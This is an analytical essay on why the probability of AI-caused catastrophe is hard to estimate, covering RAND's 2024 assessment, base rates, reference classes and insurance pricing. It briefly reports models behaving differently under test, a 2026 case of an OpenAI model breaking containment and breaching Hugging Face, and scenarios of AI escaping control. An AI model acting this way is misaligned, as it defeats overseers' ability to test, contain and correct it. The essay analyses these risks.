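# AI capability growth without international coordination: the case that it raises catastrophic risk, and why that risk is so uncertain

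## What exactly is being claimed, and by whom?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Today's can write software, analyse technical papers and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A few competing companies build them, in rival countries that have no binding agreement on how the work should proceed. People have long asked whether such systems could cause a global disaster. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, joked that the computers might keep people as pets. Governments have begun to treat the question as ordinary business only in the past few years.

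People who take the question seriously often make two claims together. The uncertainty claim is that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe from a historical record, so credible estimates vary more widely than those for asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics or nuclear war. The coordination claim is that the chance will rise over the next ten years if capabilities keep growing while rival companies and states have no binding agreement on how to develop AI. Both claims depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and people agree on that less than one might expect.

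### Where the line falls

The US Congress wrote one set of definitions into law in December 2022, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. It defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk, more narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Neither definition includes a number. The Act's named examples of such threats are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change. It covers AI only through a general phrase about emerging technologies.

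Cernev, in a paper for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defined a global catastrophe as more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) used that threshold in RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* and pointed out some odd consequences. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 counts as a global catastrophe, as do several wars and famines. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, but nobody seems to count these, so the definition must tacitly be about new and sudden events. It also leaves out slow damage and any harm not measured in deaths or dollars. Willis and colleagues therefore considered, alongside mortality, instability of ecosystems, instability of societies, and reduced human capability, meaning losses such as bodily health or control over one's surroundings.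 These additions matter more for AI than for an asteroid, because some feared harms from AI, such as a gradual loss of human control over important decisions, might kill few people at first.

Existential risk is also defined in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work started much of the academic research on the subject, included both extinction and any outcome that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. Under his definition, a permanent world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it, but it would not be one under the American statute. Even the definition of extinction varies, since some researchers count the species as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain.

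These differences can change what a headline figure means. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, the panel gave 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The survey defined catastrophic as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. One severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, and Cernev's financial threshold is a hundred times higher, so quoting the 10% without the definition leaves out most of its meaning.

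### What RAND found for the US government

The same 2022 law led to the clearest official comparison of AI with other threats. Congress made the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for a study of both kinds of risk over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA gave the work to a federally funded research centre that RAND, a policy research organisation, runs for the department. Willis and colleagues at the centre studied six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Their conclusions do not necessarily reflect the department's views.

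They searched research databases with fixed sets of keywords and read the unclassified literature they found, but did no new experiments and built no new model. They asked the same questions about each threat: what steps could lead from it to a catastrophe, what would the harm be, how good is the evidence, what could people do about it, and will the risk change in the next decade?

Willis and colleagues did not rank the six threats by probability, partly because the evidence for several of them is too thin. AI is entirely new, supereruptions are rare and lie in the distant past, and the processes behind extreme climate change are poorly understood. Structured polling of experts can sometimes fill such gaps, but Willis and colleagues expected it to fall short for very new risks and said they would have low confidence in a probability from any source. They also thought a list of percentages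 would obscure more than it revealed, because the threats arise from such different processes and what is known about each rests on such different evidence.

They did commit themselves on direction. Global catastrophic risk as a whole, they concluded, has been increasing in recent years and will probably go on increasing over the coming decade. They named four drivers: the rate and nature of technological change, the maturity of global governance and coordination, failures of human development that leave societies less stable, and interactions among the hazards themselves. Their judgement on each threat, in shortened form, was this:

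| Threat | Change over the next decade | What could raise the risk | What could lower it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | Increasing | Advance of the technology | Global agreement on norms, rules and policies; safer AI technology |
| Asteroids and comets | Constant or decreasing | Nothing listed | Better detection, some ability to respond, continued coordination |
| Nuclear war | Increasing | Proliferation; conflict among nuclear-armed states | Agreement on developing and controlling weapons |
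| Climate change | Increasing | Emissions, warming already under way, policy that falls short of its goals | Faster decarbonisation and adaptation; cooperation on policy |
| Pandemics | Increasing | Easier bioterrorism; travel and contact with new pathogens | Better detection, treatment and vaccines; global coordination |
| Supervolcanoes | Constant | Nothing listed | Better detection and response |

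The AI row is close to the coordination claim, with advancing technology on one side and global agreement on the other. But it is a judgement drawn from reading, and Willis and colleagues did not measure how much an agreement would reduce the risk. The entry is also not specific to AI, since some form of international agreement or coordination appears in the last column for five of the six threats.

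Their wording on AI is also inconsistent. They listed the risk as "Increasing" in the table, and wrote in the AI chapter that it grows as systems become more capable and more widely used. In the summary they added that large uncertainties make the extent or magnitude of the change hard to determine with any confidence. Near the end of the report they extended that doubt to whether the risk was changing at all. The most natural reading is that they thought the risk was increasing but had no idea by how much.

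Willis and colleagues treated AI mainly as an amplifier of other dangers. Unlike an asteroid, an AI system has no physical force of its own, but it can make other dangers worse in two ways. A malicious person can use it, for example to help design a pathogen, or people can rely on it in a critical system where it fails or pursues the wrong goal, as when a commander's faulty decision aid falsely indicates that enemy missiles are on their way. Willis and colleagues stressed that AI could also reduce some of these dangers, for instance by improving the detection of pandemics.

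### A sceptical verdict from 2024

Willis and colleagues were unconvinced by the most dramatic scenario, in which an AI system becomes far more capable than people, by design or by improving itself, and then draws power and resources away from them in pursuit of its own goals. They called the likelihood of this over a century unknowable and found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years. They also asked what such a system would have to do, if people did lose control of it, to cause a global catastrophe, and they considered the existing answers philosophical thought exercises. They were nearly as doubtful about AI as an amplifier of other threats, judging the evidence inadequate to show that its effects on those threats would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

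The 30-year judgement had little support even at the time. Its footnote lists two works, one on AI consciousness and one on whether the sudden jumps in language models' abilities are real. Neither topic bears very directly on whether a system could escape human control, because a machine might do that without being conscious, and its abilities might grow smoothly and still end up very large.

The date matters more, because capabilities have moved a very long way since the report came out. RAND announced it on 31 October 2024, in the newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), and its examples of language models included GPT-4 and PaLM, which are now several generations old. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank founded by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs, surveyed the field in *Converging Risks* (2026). The developments it covers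 include "evaluation awareness", a growing tendency of models to behave differently under test from how they behave in real use. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) relays the news from July 2026 that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers.

A model that escapes containment has not disempowered humanity. But Willis and colleagues were judging the evidence available at the time, and there is much more now, so their verdict should not be quoted as a current finding. Their question about what an uncontrolled system would actually do is still relevant, because greater capability alone does not answer it. The law requires a new assessment only every ten years. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, a favourable commentary published two weeks after the assessment, recommended an update every year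 or two, which looks right for AI at least.

### Who makes the uncertainty claim

In RAND's assessment, Willis and colleagues mainly contrasted asteroids and supervolcanoes with four other threats, including AI and nuclear war. For asteroids and supervolcanoes, they held, the evidence is good enough to say that a catastrophe is very unlikely. For the other four, they found deep uncertainty, meaning that analysts do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The estimates they reported for the likelihood of nuclear war this century, for example, run from negligible to more than 80%. They singled out AI for having little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling behind it, but this was a remark about the quality of the evidence, and they did not say that AI's distribution is wider than those of other threats.

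Others come closer to the claim. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the extreme variation between experts on AI is "not normal in other domains". The paper compares them with weather forecasters, who seldom differ as much as 15% and 80% on the chance of rain. This is a weak comparison, because forecasters find out the next day whether it rained and have done so thousands of times. Nobody gets that kind of practice with AI catastrophe or nuclear war.

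*Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further, calling frontier AI a "qualitatively different challenge" because many of the possible harms have not happened and nobody has thought of them. On this view, forecasters cannot even list all the events that would need probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, likewise attributed the uncertainty mainly to ignorance rather than randomness. He cited a study in which a group of concerned forecasters gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe a probability of 0.25, 250 times the 0.001 given by a group of sceptics.

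These writers are not all describing the same kind of spread. Lohn's gap is disagreement between forecasters, while the missing list in *Dark Speculation* concerns the range of possible outcomes. Either could be wide while the other was narrow. The contrast with asteroids and supervolcanoes holds on any of these readings. Data would have to settle whether AI also differs from nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and RAND's figures for nuclear war are a reason not to assume the answer.

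### Why uncertainty does not imply rising risk

Uncertainty about catastrophic risk from AI is not evidence that capability growth without international coordination raises that risk. A wide spread of estimates reflects what people know at one moment. It does not show that the risk is rising, or even that it is high. Willis and colleagues made a related point about their own ratings when they warned that low confidence in an estimate is not the same as a low probability.

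The coordination claim can hold whatever the level of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that both groups in Lohn's example accept that an unrestrained race would raise the chance of catastrophe by half. The sceptics' estimate would rise from 0.001 to 0.0015 and the concerned group's from 0.25 to 0.375. They would agree about the effect of racing, but their estimates would still differ by a factor of 250. Much of safety policy works this way. For example, we can know that removing smoke alarms makes a building more dangerous without knowing the annual probability of a fire.

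The smoke alarm case is easy, however, because everyone agrees on how alarms work. Deep uncertainty can extend to how causes lead to effects, so that people disagree even about whether something raises or lowers risk. More capable AI might help people contain pandemics as well as start them. An agreement might slow careful developers and leave careless ones alone. The coordination claim therefore needs an argument about mechanism, with evidence that rivalry erodes caution and that agreements would restore some of it. Uncertainty about the level of risk is not evidence for or against that argument.

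The main camps in the debate differ on both points. Those who see high risk, such as the careers charity 80,000 Hours in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, regard the challenges from advanced AI as the most pressing humanity faces. Some who see low risk hold what FAS calls the "mirage" view, that today's systems are fundamentally limited and the real dangers are fraud, wasted capital and distracted policymakers. A third camp rejects numerical estimates of the risk altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction by AI is too unlike anything in the past for induction to work, and that no theory exists from which to deduce the odds. Members of this camp can still accept the coordination claim, because their objection to quantified estimates doesn't rule out qualitative lessons from earlier technologies and disasters.

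## Why is there no historical record to estimate from?

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. To calculate one, an analyst chooses a set of such cases (the reference class), counts the events in it, and divides by the number of cases or the years of observation. A car insurer, for example, might count last year's crashes among drivers of a similar age in the same city, then divide by the number of those drivers. The hard part is finding enough similar cases, and for an AI catastrophe there are almost none.

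### What the other threats offer

Asteroids have the best record. Craters preserve some of the largest past impacts, and astronomers can count the objects still in orbit. Willis and colleagues give a return period (the average time between events) of about 100 years for an object 30 metres across, which could destroy a city; about 100,000 years for one of 300 metres, which could devastate a country; and about 10 million years for one of 3 kilometres, which would do damage worldwide. Astronomers have also found most of the asteroids wider than a kilometre that could hit Earth, worked out their orbits, and ruled out a collision for the next century or so. The base rate for the largest asteroids therefore probably overstates their risk over the coming decade.

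Supereruptions, which are explosive eruptions that throw out at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, have left a patchier record. Geologists have identified 47, the latest at Taupō in New Zealand about 26,500 years ago, but erosion and burial have destroyed the traces of many others. Estimates of the average time between supereruptions based on rock deposits therefore range from 17,000 to 714,000 years, depending largely on how modellers correct for the missing eruptions. Ice cores provide a separate check, because a very large eruption leaves sulphur in Greenland and Antarctica at the same time, and a count of such layers gave 14,300 years. Willis and colleagues settled on about 15,000 years, or a chance of 6.7 in 100,000 each year. Estimates differed fifty-fold even for this purely physical hazard, but they converged as researchers found more evidence and corrected better for missing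 eruptions.

Nobody has yet caused a pandemic with a pathogen designed for the purpose, and Willis and colleagues found little evidence from which to judge the risk of such a pandemic. Natural epidemics, by contrast, have left centuries of evidence, including the influenza of 1918, which killed 50 million people and possibly 100 million. Researchers have also catalogued 71 incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which laboratories exposed people to dangerous pathogens, and a laboratory accident or a botched vaccine trial may have started the influenza pandemic of 1977, which killed about 700,000.

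Scientists can forecast events without precedent if they have good theory, as they do for climate change. No modern society has lived through 4°C of global warming, yet physical models and temperature measurements let scientists estimate that the chance of exceeding it this century is below 1%, while the chance of exceeding 2°C is more than 90%. The models are much less reliable for predicting how such warming would affect food supplies, migration and war.

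Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and it ended in 1945. There have been several near misses in the 81 years since, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and a false alarm in the Soviet warning system in 1983. The mathematician Martin Hellman, whose work Willis and colleagues cite, put the chance of a large-scale nuclear war at around 1% a year, with a range of 0.3% to 3%. He used probabilistic risk assessment, a family of engineering methods that estimate the chance of a rare accident from the chances of the steps leading to it.

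The table below gives these figures as chances per decade. If the chance in any one year is p, the chance of at least one event in ten years is 1 − (1 − p)^10, which is close to 10p when p is small.

| Event | Return period or yearly chance | Chance per decade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid of about 30 m | Every 100 years | About 10% |
| Asteroid of about 300 m | Every 100,000 years | About 0.01% |
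| Asteroid of about 3 km | Every 10 million years | About one in a million |
| Supereruption | Every 15,000 years | About 0.07% |
| Large-scale nuclear war (Hellman) | 1% a year (0.3% to 3%) | About 10% (3% to 26%) |

Only the nuclear row is based on judgement instead of a physical record. It is also the only row where the range of uncertainty covers most of the values people argue about. A 3% chance per decade would justify quite different defence policies from a 26% chance.

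### What quiet years can prove

Nuclear war has not happened since 1945, and AI has not yet caused a global catastrophe. How much can anyone learn from that?

Suppose the chance of the event is the same every year, p, and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long quiet run is unlikely, so a long run is evidence against a large p. A common convention is to reject any p that would have given the run less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest value that survives, the 95% upper bound:

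p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 81 years without nuclear war, the bound is about 3.6% a year, or 31% a decade. This is weak evidence, but it lets us dismiss a chance of 10% a year throughout, which would have given the world only about two chances in 10,000 of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war. We cannot dismiss Hellman's 3%, let alone his 0.3%.

Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, and for n = 4 the bound is about 53% a year, which compounds to 99.9% over a decade. The record so far does not rule out even a 50% chance of AI causing a global catastrophe in each of those years. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

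Counting something other than years doesn't help. People have had billions of conversations with chatbots, so the formula gives a tiny upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per conversation, but they will have billions more next year. Over a future stretch as long as the one already observed, the upper bound on the chance of at least one catastrophe is 95%, whatever the unit. For extinction the method fails completely, because anyone alive to do the calculation will find no past extinction in the record.

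All of this assumes that p stays the same. That is doubtful for nuclear war, because the world's stockpile rose to about 70,000 warheads in the late 1980s and then fell, and the number of nuclear-armed states has grown. Still, the basic danger has always been that governments with missiles will misread one another. With AI, the systems themselves keep changing. Developers replace their leading systems every year or faster, and the worry is mostly about systems more capable than any so far. The chatbots of 2022 mainly answered questions, whereas in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its containment. Four years of watching less capable systems would provide little evidence about the risk from more capable ones even if the systems had stayed the same, and their frequent replacement makes that evidence weaker.

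Even the 53% figure overstates how informative the method is, because it treats four different generations of technology as four trials of the same thing.

### What should AI be compared with?

An analyst can get a longer record by treating AI as one case of an older category. But AI fits many older categories, and the estimate depends on which one the analyst picks, which is known as the reference class problem.

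In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt took Wikipedia's lists of wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, or about 2% a year. All 11 were wars, famines or epidemics. One per cent of today's population is roughly 80 million people, about eight times the 10 million deaths in the definition that RAND borrowed from Cernev. Above the 1% threshold, frequency fell roughly in proportion to severity, so an event that kills 10% of humanity should have a chance of about 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years.

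The 2% figure depends on when the count starts. The rate appears to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, which Steinhardt attributed to better record-keeping in later periods. The years since about 1960 have been unusually calm, so a count starting in 1962 would give a much lower rate. Using a looser definition that includes any event that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, Steinhardt found nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, and one of each in the second half.

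Calendar years might also be the wrong unit for measuring how often catastrophes happen. World output doubled as many times between 1900 and today as it did between the year 0 and 1900, so if catastrophes rise with economic growth, each decade should now bring far more of them than before. Steinhardt did not think the data showed this, but he had not tested it in detail.

From five centuries of data, he estimated a 5% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. He then added 10 percentage points for AI because he thinks it shares several properties with past causes of catastrophe: it can copy itself, as a pathogen does, it adapts quickly, and developers could train AI systems to coordinate in very large groups, as armies do. Those are reasonable grounds for concern, but two-thirds of his 15% total rests on his judgement about AI rather than on the historical data.

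Other reference classes lead to very different places, and Steinhardt's material covers several of them.

Steinhardt notes that none of the many technologies people have invented has by itself caused a catastrophe by his definition. If we counted 100 major technologies, for illustration, the formula above would give an upper bound of about 3% per technology. If we counted 30, the bound would be nearly 10%. There is no agreed list, so an analyst can change the bound by dividing the history of invention more or less finely. It is also unclear whether a technology such as the machine gun should count as having caused a catastrophe, since it was used to kill enormous numbers of people, but in wars that politicians started.

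Industrial accidents happen all the time, but Steinhardt left technological disasters out of his dataset because their death tolls were so much smaller than those of wars and epidemics. If AI belongs with industrial accidents, we should expect frequent accidents but no global catastrophe.

People who fear a loss of control often prefer a biological comparison, in which a more capable species arrives and others disappear. About 34% of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4% expected at the usual background rate. According to the review that Steinhardt followed, humans caused much of this, and climate change made it worse. Spread over 40,000 years, the loss amounts to a chance of about one in 10,000 per species per decade. An alarming estimate requires counting encounters with humans instead of years, and assuming that an encounter with AI would run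 its course much faster. Most predators also do not wipe out their prey, because prey evolve defences and because predators starve when prey become scarce. Steinhardt left open whether more intelligent species often drive less intelligent ones to extinction.

Finally, one could use all past events of mass death, which gives a risk of 2% a year, or about 18% a decade, at the 1% threshold. This figure combines every cause, and AI caused none of the events. It can help gauge how dangerous the world has been, but not how much risk AI adds.

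The choice of reference class can therefore change the estimate from almost zero to roughly one in five per decade. More data on any of these classes would not settle which to use, because that depends on whether AI is more like a machine or more like a rival species, and people disagree about exactly that.

### The case against any number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the stronger conclusion that governments should not use probabilities of extinction from AI at all. They argue that a state owes a justification to the people whose actions it restricts, and that nobody can justify these probabilities to a sceptic. They don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events.

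Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI. The first is to reason from past cases, which is harder for some events than others. Coin tosses are the easiest. Estimates for car accidents are less certain and might vary by 20% with the choice of data. Political events such as a country leaving the eurozone are harder still, though an exit at least resembles other broken agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor place extinction from AI well beyond all of these. They grant that there is never a single correct reference class and that the difference is one of degree. But they argue that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents don't help with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

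Alternatively, the forecaster could reason from theory. Narayanan and Kapoor consider asteroids the exception among extinction risks, because scientists can estimate how often large impacts occur from the observed frequency of thousands of small ones, and can use nuclear test data to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is nothing similar for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far shakier than the asteroid physics. It also doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

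Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which we might trust if they had a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI, and that standard scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that if the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, one common scoring rule would need around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better, and another would need around a trillion.

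This last argument proves less than they think. The numbers are so large because nearly all of the imagined questions are about ordinary events, on which the two forecasters agree. Suppose the test instead used 300 unrelated questions to which the second forecaster had answered 1%. If the true chances were tiny and none of the events happened, the formula for quiet years would cast doubt on the 1%. So people can detect exaggeration of rare risks, at least down to about that level, by testing forecasters on rare events. Their point about transfer is much harder to answer. Even an excellent record on 300 rare events in finance or public health would not show that the forecaster understood AI.

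### Replies to the sceptics

If the lack of a record disqualifies estimates of AI risk, it should also count against estimates of some other risks. Willis and colleagues say that there is no credible probability distribution for global nuclear war, and they found little evidence for judging the risk of engineered pandemics. Governments still spend heavily on preventing both, mostly without relying on a particular probability. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that governments choose policies that make sense across a range of possible risks. The lack of a reliable number is therefore a poor reason for doing nothing.

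Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader who commented on the essay raised a related objection, asking how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Like the coordination claim, theirs is about the direction of the risk rather than its level, so they need to support it by explaining how restrictions would increase the risk.

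Another commenter argued that even with more data, it would be hard to separate the risk from AI from people's efforts to reduce it. We can define the risk from asteroids if nobody tries to deflect them, and the risk from climate change if nobody deliberately cuts emissions. It is hard to describe a world with AI but no safety effort, because companies want products that do what their customers ask, so part of safety work is simply product development. Any estimate of AI risk therefore includes a guess about how careful people will be. A historical record, if one existed, would also reflect how careful people had been, as well as the technology itself.

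The most practical way around the missing record is to use small incidents to estimate the risk of large ones. Asteroid forecasting works this way, and near misses play a similar role for nuclear war. Researchers could log every case of an AI system that deceives its operators, evades a control or helps with an attack, and track how the frequency changes with severity.

Extrapolation of this kind can go wrong even where the data are good. In Steinhardt's study, events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity occurred at a rate of about 0.08 a year. His rule that frequency falls in proportion to severity would then predict 0.008 events a year that killed at least 1%, but the actual rate was 0.02, or 2.5 times higher. For AI, the extrapolation has to cover a larger gap in severity. A worse problem is that a chatbot that invents a legal case and a system that seizes control of a power grid may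 have nothing in common except that both are called AI, whereas small and large asteroids obey the same physics. Incidents are most informative when they involve the same mechanism as the feared catastrophe, such as a system working around the people supervising it. They can show that one step toward the catastrophe is possible, and perhaps that it is becoming more common, but we can't yet use them to estimate how likely the whole sequence is.

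### How insurers manage without a loss history

Insurers have to price AI risk even without an adequate record of past losses, because companies already want cover for the systems they use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) starts from the standard formula for expected loss, which multiplies the cost of an incident by its probability per unit of use and by the amount of use. Insurers could in principle meter the use. They can use red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to see how badly it can fail, to help estimate the cost. If testers cannot get a system to make an unauthorised payment even under sustained attack, the insurer can assume a lower ceiling on that kind of loss. Probability is the hardest of the three to estimate, and will stay hard until the industry has built up actuarial tables, which list how often losses occur.

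*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) deals with the missing insurance claims by writing scenarios, assigning a cost to each, and checking those costs against records of cyberattacks and software failures. The records can check only the size of losses, not how often they occur, because nobody knows whether AI agents will fail as often as older software did. Early insurers of cyberattacks, terrorism and pandemics used the same approach to test plans under stated assumptions, not to estimate the true rate.

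Catastrophic losses are even harder to estimate, because they hit many customers at once. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that the mathematics for such losses is mature but there are no data to use in it. Its only suggestion is to borrow figures from cloud outages, software supply chain failures and faulty model updates. That seems reasonable for an AI service that stops working, but much less convincing for one that keeps working and does something harmful.

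*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) examines what would happen if a model that many companies build on failed. Developers publish reports of past outages, so insurers have at least a rough idea of how often this happens. But even a decent base rate would not make the risk insurable, because every customer would claim at once, and a premium high enough to cover the worst case would be more than any of them would pay.

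*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives a more hopeful account of the industry's past. It reviews how insurers priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear meltdowns and terrorism when these were new to them, and concludes that they have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well. Part of its evidence is the loss ratio, which is claims paid as a share of premiums. But an insurer that charges far too little for a rare disaster can have a healthy loss ratio until the disaster happens, so this measure has the same weakness as a run of quiet years.

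*Dark Speculation*, by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, starts from a standard insurance model in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from a random number of events, each of random size. Using the model requires a list of possible events, which AI forecasters lack. Anyone who relies only on observed events implicitly gives zero probability to everything that has not happened yet. Carpenter and colleagues therefore propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, repeating the process to identify possible events before they occur. In their mathematical model, this does better than relying on history, under certain assumptions about what the work costs. They also expect it to calm some fears, since a vaguely imagined catastrophe may look less likely once someone has to spell out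 each step.

Carpenter and colleagues model their proposal on an exercise in the US government's terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 the government asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had ever taken place, but insurers only had to estimate what it would cost them, not how likely it was. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues would have underwriters estimate the probability of a catastrophe as well, and underwriters would have no more past cases to go on than anyone else.

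## What does it mean for a risk to have a wide distribution?

People say that a risk has a wide distribution when estimates of it are far apart, when each person making an estimate is unsure of it, or when the results could be anything from very good to very bad. If a panel of underwriters estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, as Carpenter and colleagues propose, the first two descriptions would probably both apply.

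A risk can have a wide distribution in three senses. One is a single person's uncertainty about a probability, as when an analyst can only place the chance of catastrophe somewhere between 0.1% and 20%. Another is disagreement between people, such as the concerned and sceptical forecasters in Lohn's example, who may each have been confident in their own estimates. The third is the range of outcomes that could happen, whatever their probability. Someone who stakes a house on a fair coin toss knows the odds exactly but still faces a wide range of outcomes.

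One kind of uncertainty can shrink while another stays the same. If forecasters read one another's work and all settle on 5%, their disagreement disappears, but they may know no more about AI than they did before.

Advanced AI has an unusually wide range of possible outcomes, from new medicines and great wealth to human extinction. An asteroid either hits the Earth or misses it, and nobody gains from a hit. Willis and colleagues use the term "net risk" for the danger that remains after counting the benefits of its source and people's efforts to reduce it. They found this idea much more useful for AI than for asteroids and supervolcanoes. The potential benefits complicate AI policy, because a measure that prevents some of the worst outcomes may also prevent some of the best.

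### Can a one-off event have a distribution over its probability?

Some people think it makes no sense to be uncertain about the probability of a single event. An AI catastrophe will happen or it won't, and no long series of trials will reveal a true frequency. On this view, a probability is just a person's degree of belief, and each person has one number for each event. Someone who gives a 40% chance to "the risk is 2%" and a 60% chance to "the risk is 7%" should take the weighted average and say 5%.

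For a single bet, that is correct. But the spread can be informative if each probability depends on a fact people could discover. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a one in ten chance that a contractor built a bridge with substandard steel. The bridge has a 0.1% chance of collapsing this year if the steel is good and a 20% chance if it is bad, so her overall figure is about 2.1%. A second bridge might also have a 2.1% chance of collapse, from ordinary wear she has already measured. She should offer the same odds on both bridges, but the first is the only one where testing the steel would tell her whether to close the road.

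A distribution over a probability therefore means something only if the analyst says which unknown facts it covers. For AI, these might include how hard it is to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend, or whether people could shut down a system that resisted. The choice of facts also affects the width. If the engineer imagined knowing everything about the first bridge, its chance of collapse would be either 0 or 100%, and her 2.1% would become the widest possible distribution with that average. Two analysts can agree completely about a risk and still report different widths because one has imagined learning more than the other.

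### Deep uncertainty

Sometimes analysts can't agree on any distribution. This is one form of the deep uncertainty that Willis and colleagues found for AI. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) applied the term to cases where people don't know or can't agree on the models, the probabilities or the values, and any one of these is enough. They were writing about policies whose effects last for decades, such as those on sustainable development.

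AI seems to meet every condition. People disagree about models, for example about whether more capable systems would tend to escape control or would be dangerous mainly in the hands of malicious users. They disagree about probabilities, as Lohn's two groups did. They also disagree about values, such as how much economic benefit is worth giving up for a small reduction in the chance of extinction, and more data would help least with that disagreement.

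Willis and colleagues built RAND's assessment around storylines, which describe how a threat could develop from its first causes to its final harm, instead of around probabilities. They argued that people respond more readily to described events than to percentages, and that a storyline shows which links in the chain researchers understand and where someone could intervene. Planners can also use it to test whether an existing policy would work. This is a sensible way to find possible actions, but it is less useful for deciding how much to spend on each threat, which is hard without at least a rough idea of how likely each one is.

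Willis and colleagues used "aleatory" and "epistemic" in a way that could mislead readers who know some statistics. Statisticians normally call uncertainty "aleatory" when it comes from chance and "epistemic" when it comes from ignorance that research could reduce. Willis and colleagues nearly reversed this, using "aleatory" for what researchers could find out and "epistemic" for what they could not. They classed the chance of nuclear war as unknowable, though they accepted that research can sometimes move a question from one group to the other.

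### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Even a precise estimate depends on the argument behind it. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist who had studied the question spoke of a probability below 10^-40. But the chance that a physicist has made a mistake is far larger than that.

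Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance of catastrophe with a flawed argument. The reader's estimate of the total risk should therefore be about a thousand times the report's, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

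The chance that the report has a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine a safety analysis for an earlier American accelerator, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

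That analysis did contain a flaw, because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth, and anyone able to observe this must live on a planet that has survived. The accelerator had been running for five years before two researchers noticed the flaw. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion.

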